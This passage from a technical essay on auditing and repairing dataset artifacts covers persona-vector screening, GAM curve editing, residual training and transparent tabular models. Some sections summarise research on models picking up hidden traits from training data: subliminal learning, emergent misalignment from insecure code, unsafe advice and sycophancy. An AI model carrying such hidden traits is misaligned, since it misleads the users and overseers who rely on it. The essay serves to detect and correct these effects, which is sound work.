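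These side effects transferred between models more readily than subliminal learning does. Ye and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to design the datasets, yet 72% of the datasets significantly increased the behaviour in all five other models tested. Among the datasets whose effect no automated auditor predicted, the figure was 53%. The effects were often small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. An algorithm searched for datasets with these effects, so the results don't show how often ordinary training data has them.

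### Reading the data through the model

One response to these failures is to examine the data with the model that will train on it. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed persona vectors for this purpose. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is a difference between two averages:

v = average internal activity in responses with a trait − average internal activity in responses without it

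To screen a dataset for dishonesty, an auditor builds v for dishonesty, runs the model on each training example, and records its internal activity a. The example's score is its projection on the vector:

score = (a · v) / |v|

Examples with high scores resemble dishonest responses when measured with the model, even if a human reader sees nothing wrong with them. The auditor can compare the dataset's average score with the average for the model's own answers to the same prompts.

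Related methods suggest how well internal activity predicts the result of training. Blank and colleagues measured how strongly a steering vector for each of 16 animals changed an untrained model's preferences. This effect correlated at 0.75 with the preference that students later acquired, and preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer. However, they built the vectors from the teacher's instructions, which an auditor usually wouldn't have. Bhalla and colleagues also used a model's own features to predict the effects of preference training. Their predictions were good for broad changes but weaker for rare ones.

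*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activity on test questions before finetuning could help predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes previewing a dataset's effect on a model without training on it, by adding the dataset's average activity to the model and watching how its answers change.

These methods lack much of what makes a data surrogate useful. A persona vector is a long list of numbers from an opaque model, and a high score comes without a rule that anyone can check. The auditor has to name a trait before building its vector, so an unexpected side effect can go unnoticed. The result also applies to one base model and may not hold for another.

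Egan and colleagues removed the need to name the trait, but their method requires training. The auditor finetunes the same base model on several datasets from one teacher, finds the weight change that recurs most consistently, and amplifies it until the model begins to mention the trait in unrelated answers. The calculation always returns some weight change, so the auditor still has to check whether it corresponds to a trait.

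Tracing a learned trait back to individual examples has been unreliable. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) used training gradients to estimate how much each list of numbers contributed to a preference. For a Qwen model that had learned to prefer dogs, the highest-scoring 30% of examples were enough to produce the full effect. The scores worked less well for elephants, and on OLMo most were no better than chance at ranking whole examples.

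Short of reading the data, a developer can use one measurement of a trained model to estimate another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice about one subject and tested them on others. The two rates of unsafe answers followed approximately

Φ⁻¹(rate on a new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α is −1 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions will give them to about 34% of questions about home repairs. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line without one model and then predicted that model's rates, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The formula helps only after someone has trained the model and thought to measure the trait.

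### False alarms

An odd-looking curve can reflect a real difference between people. If patients on long-term dialysis account for the fall in risk at very high creatinine levels in MIMIC-IV, forcing the curve to keep rising would make the model overstate their risk.

Other odd shapes are accidents. If each of 46 curves had an independent 5% chance of showing a convincing bump by luck, the auditor would expect two or three bumps and have a 91% chance of seeing at least one. Experts can usually think of a reason for an odd shape, even one that the fitting algorithm could produce by itself, such as the dip at 175 in the blood pressure curves of Chang and colleagues.

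As a precaution, the auditor could ask the expert to sketch the expected curve before seeing the fitted one. The auditor could also shuffle the outcomes, refit the model, and mix some of the resulting curves in with the originals. If the expert explains both kinds with equal confidence, those explanations are poor evidence that the bumps in the original curves are real.

An opaque model can also make little use of a real artifact, as RoBERTa did with SNLI. Srikanth and Rudinger found the same thing on a second dataset, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, learning that a man in a restaurant is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. RoBERTa scored 65% from the new sentence alone and 82% with the full text. They then edited the hypothesis in 300 examples to reverse the correct label, but kept the new sentence the same. RoBERTa chose the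 reversed label about 75% of the time, so it had not simply memorised cues in the new sentence.

This result doesn't show that other models ignore such cues, and *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* found that some rely on them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether language models rely on such cues when they judge where an AI agent made a mistake. The researchers move a cue elsewhere in the agent's record but leave the mistake where it was, so any change in the model's verdict must come from the cue.

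### How reliably people find planted flaws

Whether an audit works also depends on the person reading the model. In the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, 4 of 11 participants noticed the planted missing-value error. With so few participants, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The estimate for GAMs alone is even less precise, because some participants saw SHAP explanations instead.

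*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes hour-long sessions in which seven data scientists used GAM Changer, a tool for editing a GAM's curves, on a model of loan defaults. The sessions tested whether the tool was useful and easy to use, but did not measure how many flaws people found. Ye and colleagues ran a larger study, with 168 predictions, but their participants read raw training examples instead of a fitted model.

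A more useful experiment would give readers a mix of flawed and clean models without telling them which were which, then count the flaws they missed and the clean curves they flagged.

### What a clean audit means

After a clean audit, the auditor can report which patterns the search could have found and did not. For a table, a defensible report might read, "Using these 46 inputs, an additive model with pairwise terms and a set of sparse trees, we found no unwanted pattern that affects more than 1% of the records." The 1% threshold should come from the penalty settings or from a test with planted artifacts. Saying that "the data contain no artifacts" would go beyond the evidence, because an audit can miss patterns, as the pneumonia team's rules did.

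Planted artifacts can also be used to estimate how often the reader misses artifacts. If a reader finds all 20 planted artifacts, the true miss rate for artifacts of that kind is probably below 14%, at 95% confidence. Finding all 60 would lower the limit to about 5%. But finding misplaced averages in a table is little evidence that the reader would find XOR patterns or hidden traits.

A clean dataset doesn't guarantee a clean model either, because a pretrained language model brings patterns from its earlier training, as models do when tested on TruthfulQA without being trained on it. Testing the trained model helps, but the auditor has to choose the prompts with the training data in mind. Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o, trained on 20% insecure code, would have passed a test of standard questions but failed one that asked for answers formatted as code.

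## Repairing the data or replacing the opaque model

Once a test confirms that the opaque model uses an artifact, the developer can delete the input, change the training, change the data, or use a transparent model instead. Correcting the surrogate does not change the opaque model, so the developer should check that every repair affects the model people will use.

Checking that the opaque model relies on a cue before repairing the data avoids wasted repairs. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface cues in MultiNLI, each written as a short program that returns true or false. They kept ten that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data, then had examples rewritten to remove each cue without changing the correct label. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa's on six. Neither network relied on the cue that combined "always"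 or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its label by about ten in the data. In two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 cues they could test affected BERT. When they trained a new model to avoid such cues in one of the sets, accuracy stayed at about 92%.

### Deleting the input

Deletion reaches the opaque model if the developer retrains it, but other inputs may carry the same pattern. Suppose that asthma lowers the recorded risk of death by 2 percentage points and wheezing has no effect of its own. If 60% of wheezing patients have asthma and 5% of other patients do, a model that sees only wheezing will learn that it lowers the risk by

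2 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 1.1 points

Deleting the column weakens the artifact but spreads it to more people. The model now underestimates the risk for every wheezing patient, including those who never had asthma.

*Why Removing Features Isn't Enough* (2023), from the developers of the data-mining program Orange, describes a simple check, which is to predict the deleted input from the remaining ones. If the predictions are accurate, a retrained model could recover the pattern, though only testing that model will show whether it does. Deletion is the right repair for an input that leaks the outcome, such as the total repaid on a loan.

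Biased cues can rarely be deleted from text. He, Zha and Wang (2019) point out in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* that removing words from a sentence can destroy its meaning. For example, "not" may be a cue for contradiction, but a model can't understand the sentence without it. The flaw is the word's strong association with one label in that dataset.

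Caruana advises keeping inputs such as asthma, race and sex in the data, fitting a model that people can read, and then correcting the effects it learned for those inputs. During fitting, the asthma term absorbs the effect of asthma, so the model is less likely to use wheezing as a proxy for it. The developer can then set the asthma term to zero. This works less well if the model splits the effect between asthma and a nearly identical input, as an EBM would, and the developer then has to correct both terms.

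### Editing a curve

GAM Changer, the editing tool presented in *Interpretability, Then What?*, lets users make such corrections without programming. The user loads a trained GAM and a sample of records into a web browser, selects part of a curve, and chooses an operation. The tool can draw a straight line between two points, level a stretch, remove an input's effect entirely, or make a stretch consistently rise or fall while changing it as little as possible. It then recalculates accuracy for the whole sample, for the people in the selected region, and for any chosen subgroup. It also records each edit and the reason for it, so that others can review or undo it.

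A physician used it on a model that predicted which children would be treated for sepsis, fitted to records of 26,564 patients. Predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician levelled the dip so that feverish children would not look safer than they were. For fast breathing, the team made predicted risk never fall as breathing rate increased, but did not force it into a straight line. A straight line would have erased a plateau among children taking 8 to 28 more breaths a minute than normal for their age, many of whom have asthma or bronchiolitis and don't need treatment for sepsis.

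The team also edited the pneumonia model. They gave patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones, smoothed the jump at 86, and set the effect of asthma to zero. The first edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. This drop is little evidence of whether the edit was right, because the test records contain the same treatment effects as the training records, and a correct repair may well lower the score. Setting asthma to zero is only a cautious first step, because asthmatics sent home could be at higher risk than average.

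People disagree about what to edit. One model of loan repayment predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than applicants with a little. Five of the seven data scientists who tried the tool thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience of credit. Two of those five raised the curve anyway. One thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt, and the other worried that anyone could use such a tool to add whatever relationship they wanted. The edit history lets others see such changes but doesn't prevent bad ones.

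These edits to the GAM do not change a separately trained network, which learned its own weights from labels that remain unchanged. Retraining the network on the same records would teach it the same pattern again. A developer could train the network to imitate the edited GAM, but it would then have little advantage over the GAM. To keep the network's extra accuracy, the developer has to build the correction into its training.

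### Training around the artifact

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He and colleagues published the same basic method at about the same time:

1. Fit a model that receives only the artifact, and freeze it.
2. Train the main model on the full input, but multiply its probabilities by those of the artifact model before calculating the loss.
3. Throw the artifact model away and use the main model alone.

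If the main model gives class k the probability pₖ and the artifact model gives it bₖ, the combined prediction is

p̂ₖ = pₖ × bₖ / (sum of pⱼ × bⱼ over all classes j)

Suppose there are two classes, and the artifact model gives the right class a probability of 0.9 while the main model, early in training, gives it 0.5. Multiplying the models' probabilities gives 0.45 for the right class and 0.05 for the wrong one, which normalizes to a combined prediction of 0.9 for the right class. The error signal that adjusts the main model is 1 minus the predicted probability of the right class. It falls from 0.5 in ordinary training to 0.1, because the artifact alone is nearly enough to predict the right class. When the artifact points to the wrong class, the artifact model gives the right one only 0.1, so the combined prediction is 0.1 and the error signal rises to 0.9.

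If the artifact predicts the correct label in 90% of examples, those examples push the main model towards the artifact with a total force of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the counterexamples push it away with a force of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The two forces cancel, so the main model gains nothing by learning the artifact. In ordinary training, the forces would be 0.45 towards the artifact and only 0.05 away from it.

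The audit's data surrogate can serve as the artifact model once the developer has restricted it to the unwanted inputs. Clark and colleagues did something similar for MultiNLI, using a linear classifier with five measures of word overlap between the two sentences. Leaving in legitimate inputs harms the main model, because training then pushes it less to learn from those inputs. When He and colleagues used an artifact model that received all the words of both sentences, the accuracy of one of their weaker networks on ordinary MultiNLI examples fell from 72.2% to 56.3%.

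The table gives scores before and after. In HANS, a conflict test set for MultiNLI, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but often doesn't follow from it. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading sentences to the passages of a question-answering dataset. VQA-CP changes which answers are common for each type of question about a photograph.

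| Source | Main model | Conflict set | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT | HANS: 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.2 → 83.0 |
| Clark and colleagues | Question-answering network | Adversarial SQuAD: 42.5 → 51.8 | 80.6 → 75.9 |
| Clark and colleagues | Network for questions about images | VQA-CP: 39.2 → 52.1 | Not given |
| He and colleagues | BERT | HANS, reordered words that don't follow (F1 score): 7.8 → 70.9 | 84.5 → 81.7 |
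| Ravuru and Srivastava | BERT | HANS: 52.4 → 65.0 | Within 1.2 points |

The gains on conflict sets are real but uneven. In the VQA-CP experiment, plain multiplication reached only 39.9. The larger gain came from a version that learns how much weight to give the artifact on each example, with a penalty to keep it from giving none. Clark and colleagues tuned that penalty on the test set, so the results for VQA-CP and Adversarial SQuAD are optimistic. On HANS, giving less weight to examples that the artifact model got right scored 69.2, which was better than multiplication. He and colleagues also tried an artifact model that was given only the hypothesis and so could not use overlap. It raised the score of 7.8 to 79.8, more than the model designed for overlap did, although it helped less on the other two kinds of HANS example. Some of the improvement therefore comes from something other than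 removing the named artifact.

Multiplication also assumes that, among examples with the same label, the artifact is unrelated to the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by planting a cue together with a second marker that showed when the cue was unreliable. The trained model then overcorrected. Where the cue was random, the model assigned the label it suggested an average probability of only 22.5%, when a third would have been neutral. The version with learned trust assigned it 34.5%.

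Stronger pretraining left less to repair on HANS, where RoBERTa scored 74.5 before any correction and Ravuru and Srivastava's method added 4.1 points. Stronger pretraining didn't help on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, where RoBERTa's uncorrected accuracy on its worst combination of identity group and label was 55.7%, below BERT's 59.0%. Multiplication raised BERT's figure to 66.0%, and retraining only the last layer on data that balanced each cue against the labels raised it to 71.8%. The developer can't know in advance which method will suit a dataset, so they need a conflict set to find out.

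The same approach works on reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trains a 7-billion-parameter reward model alongside a much smaller one meant to absorb the preference for long responses. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a small model to a reward model's scores using only length, then uses the fitted relation to remove the effect of length. That small model is a model surrogate with one input, so an auditor could replace it with a single curve and inspect the curve.

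### Other repairs for language models

Some methods change how a language model learns without a separate artifact model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained Llama 3 8B on reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating, and added an instruction telling the model to rely on that pattern. They then tested the model without the instruction on reviews where the pattern was reversed. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the artifact. The method takes little extra work, but Bhalla and colleagues found that it didn't reliably protect refusals during preference training.

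Developers can also remove a concept from the model's internal activity during training, which resembles deleting an input and has the same drawback. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes removing only the learned link between the concept and the label, so the model can still use the concept where it is relevant.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, repair a model after training. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, split the difference into components ordered by size, and keep only the largest. They tested this on four datasets and three language models of up to 7 billion parameters. It reduced the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and those that don't by 23% to 68%, and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. But they chose how much to discard by measuring the gap,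 so a developer would still need labelled examples of both kinds.

In another experiment, a planted marker gave away the label of every training review. No useful component remained, so discarding the changes simply restored the original model. This raised accuracy from about 51% to 87% because the original model could already do the task.

### Collecting new data or changing the labels

Residual training fails in the same situation. If the artifact predicts every training label perfectly, the combined prediction is always right, so the error signal is zero and the main model learns nothing. He and colleagues tested this by planting a cue in SNLI. When 90% of training examples contained the answer, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy on test examples with a random cue, while residual training lost at most about 5. When every training example contained the answer, both methods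 did no better than guessing. In that case, the developer has to find or write examples in which the cue does not match the label.

Adding counterexamples is often the simplest repair for text. Anyone can write a sentence pair with overlapping words and decide whether one sentence follows from the other, and Clark and colleagues accept that training on examples like those in HANS would easily solve it. But examples written from one template may fix the problem only for that template. If the dataset already contains enough counterexamples, pruning may suffice, as with TruthfulQA. Developers can also relabel preference pairs or adjust the reward.

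Medical records are harder to repair because nobody can fill in the missing outcomes. The pneumonia data contain no asthmatics treated at home, so changing the weights, loss or model cannot recover their risk. Setting the asthma effect to zero replaces a misleading estimate with an assumption. Better evidence would have to come from places or periods where doctors treated similar patients differently, or from a trial limited to patients whose risk is low enough to make it ethical.

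Another option is to change what the model predicts. If the label were "died or needed intensive care", an asthmatic saved by intensive care would count as a high-risk patient. Good treatment would then no longer make that patient appear low-risk, but the model's predictions would reflect doctors' habits about whom to send to intensive care.

### Using the transparent model itself

If a transparent model makes the decisions, auditors don't need to check whether their findings transfer to an opaque model, because the model they read is the one people use. An edit to its curve takes effect at once. The pneumonia team chose a transparent model in the 1990s.

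*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends replacing opaque models with transparent ones for high-stakes decisions. An explanation of an opaque model can't be entirely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. When something goes wrong, they have to investigate both the model and the surrogate.

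Rudin also argues that opaque models, usually justified by their higher accuracy, are often no more accurate than transparent ones on tables with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Reading the models let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose. Fixing these improved predictions far more than switching algorithms did, a gain that is missed when algorithms are compared only on fixed data.

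There is a theoretical reason to expect that accurate transparent models exist. When many different models fit the data about equally well, that set of models, called the Rashomon set, probably contains a simple one. Rudin presents this as a likely explanation, but how hard such a model is to find remains an open question. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it, a transparent additive model won a prize and was as accurate as the opaque entries.

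Simple models are also easier to use correctly. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Judges may not know that the score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, whereas a three-rule list would make the omission obvious. But a company can't charge for each use of a rule that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent one exists. A weaker proposal would require developers to report how accurate a transparent alternative is.

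The accuracy argument has weakened since then. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tabular data by Elo, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. A tuned combination of EBMs scored 1292, LightGBM (a boosted-tree method) scored 1532, and RealMLP (a neural network) scored 1569. At those ratings, LightGBM would beat the EBMs on about 80% of datasets. The best method's error was on average 14.4% lower than the EBMs' and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. If the EBMs had an AUC of 0.850, a 14.4% lower error would mean an AUC of about 0.872.

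Opaque models have since improved further. Tabular foundation models learn from many other tables before they see the user's data. *TabTune* (2025) puts their usual advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives TabPFN-3 an Elo of 1638 with default settings, against 1482 for RealMLP. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. By November 2026, a ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets, printed in *TabAbax* (2026), included Kumo-Tabular, which won about 95% of its comparisons.

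Developers can therefore no longer safely assume that a GAM will match the best opaque model on tabular data. These results are averages, though, and the EBM was the best method on one of TabArena's datasets. Artifacts that hold in both the training and test data also raise benchmark scores, so part of an opaque model's lead may be accuracy that the developer doesn't want. It makes more sense to compare the repaired models, on both an ordinary test set and a conflict set. A hospital may gladly accept a 1-point loss in that comparison for a model its doctors can check, but a 5-point loss could lead to more deaths.

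For text and images, replacing the opaque model is rarely an option. A classifier that uses only word counts can't distinguish who visited whom, and in preference data the readable features of Movva and colleagues captured about two thirds of a small reward model's signal. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a known sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was roughly as accurate as the networks it was based on. People can see which parts it compared, but they still can't read the whole rule because another deep network computes the similarity. Nobody has a rule list or additive model that can hold a conversation or write a program, so developers of language models have to repair the data or the training and then test the result.

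| Finding | Repair to try first | Does it reach the opaque model? | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input leaks the outcome | Delete it | Yes, after retraining | Whether other inputs predict the deleted one |
| A wrong effect in a table, and a GAM is accurate enough | Use the GAM and edit the curve | No, the GAM replaces it | Related inputs, heat maps and affected groups |
| A known cue in text, with some counterexamples | Train around the cue, or balance the data | Yes | A conflict set that nobody used for tuning |
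| A cue that gives away every label | Collect or write counterexamples | Yes, after retraining | Examples unlike those just added |
| An unwanted preference | Relabel or remove pairs, or adjust the reward | Yes, after retraining | Earlier training data and useful behaviour |
| Treatment has changed the outcome | Get new outcome data or change the label | Only after retraining on them | Whether the new label matches the decision |
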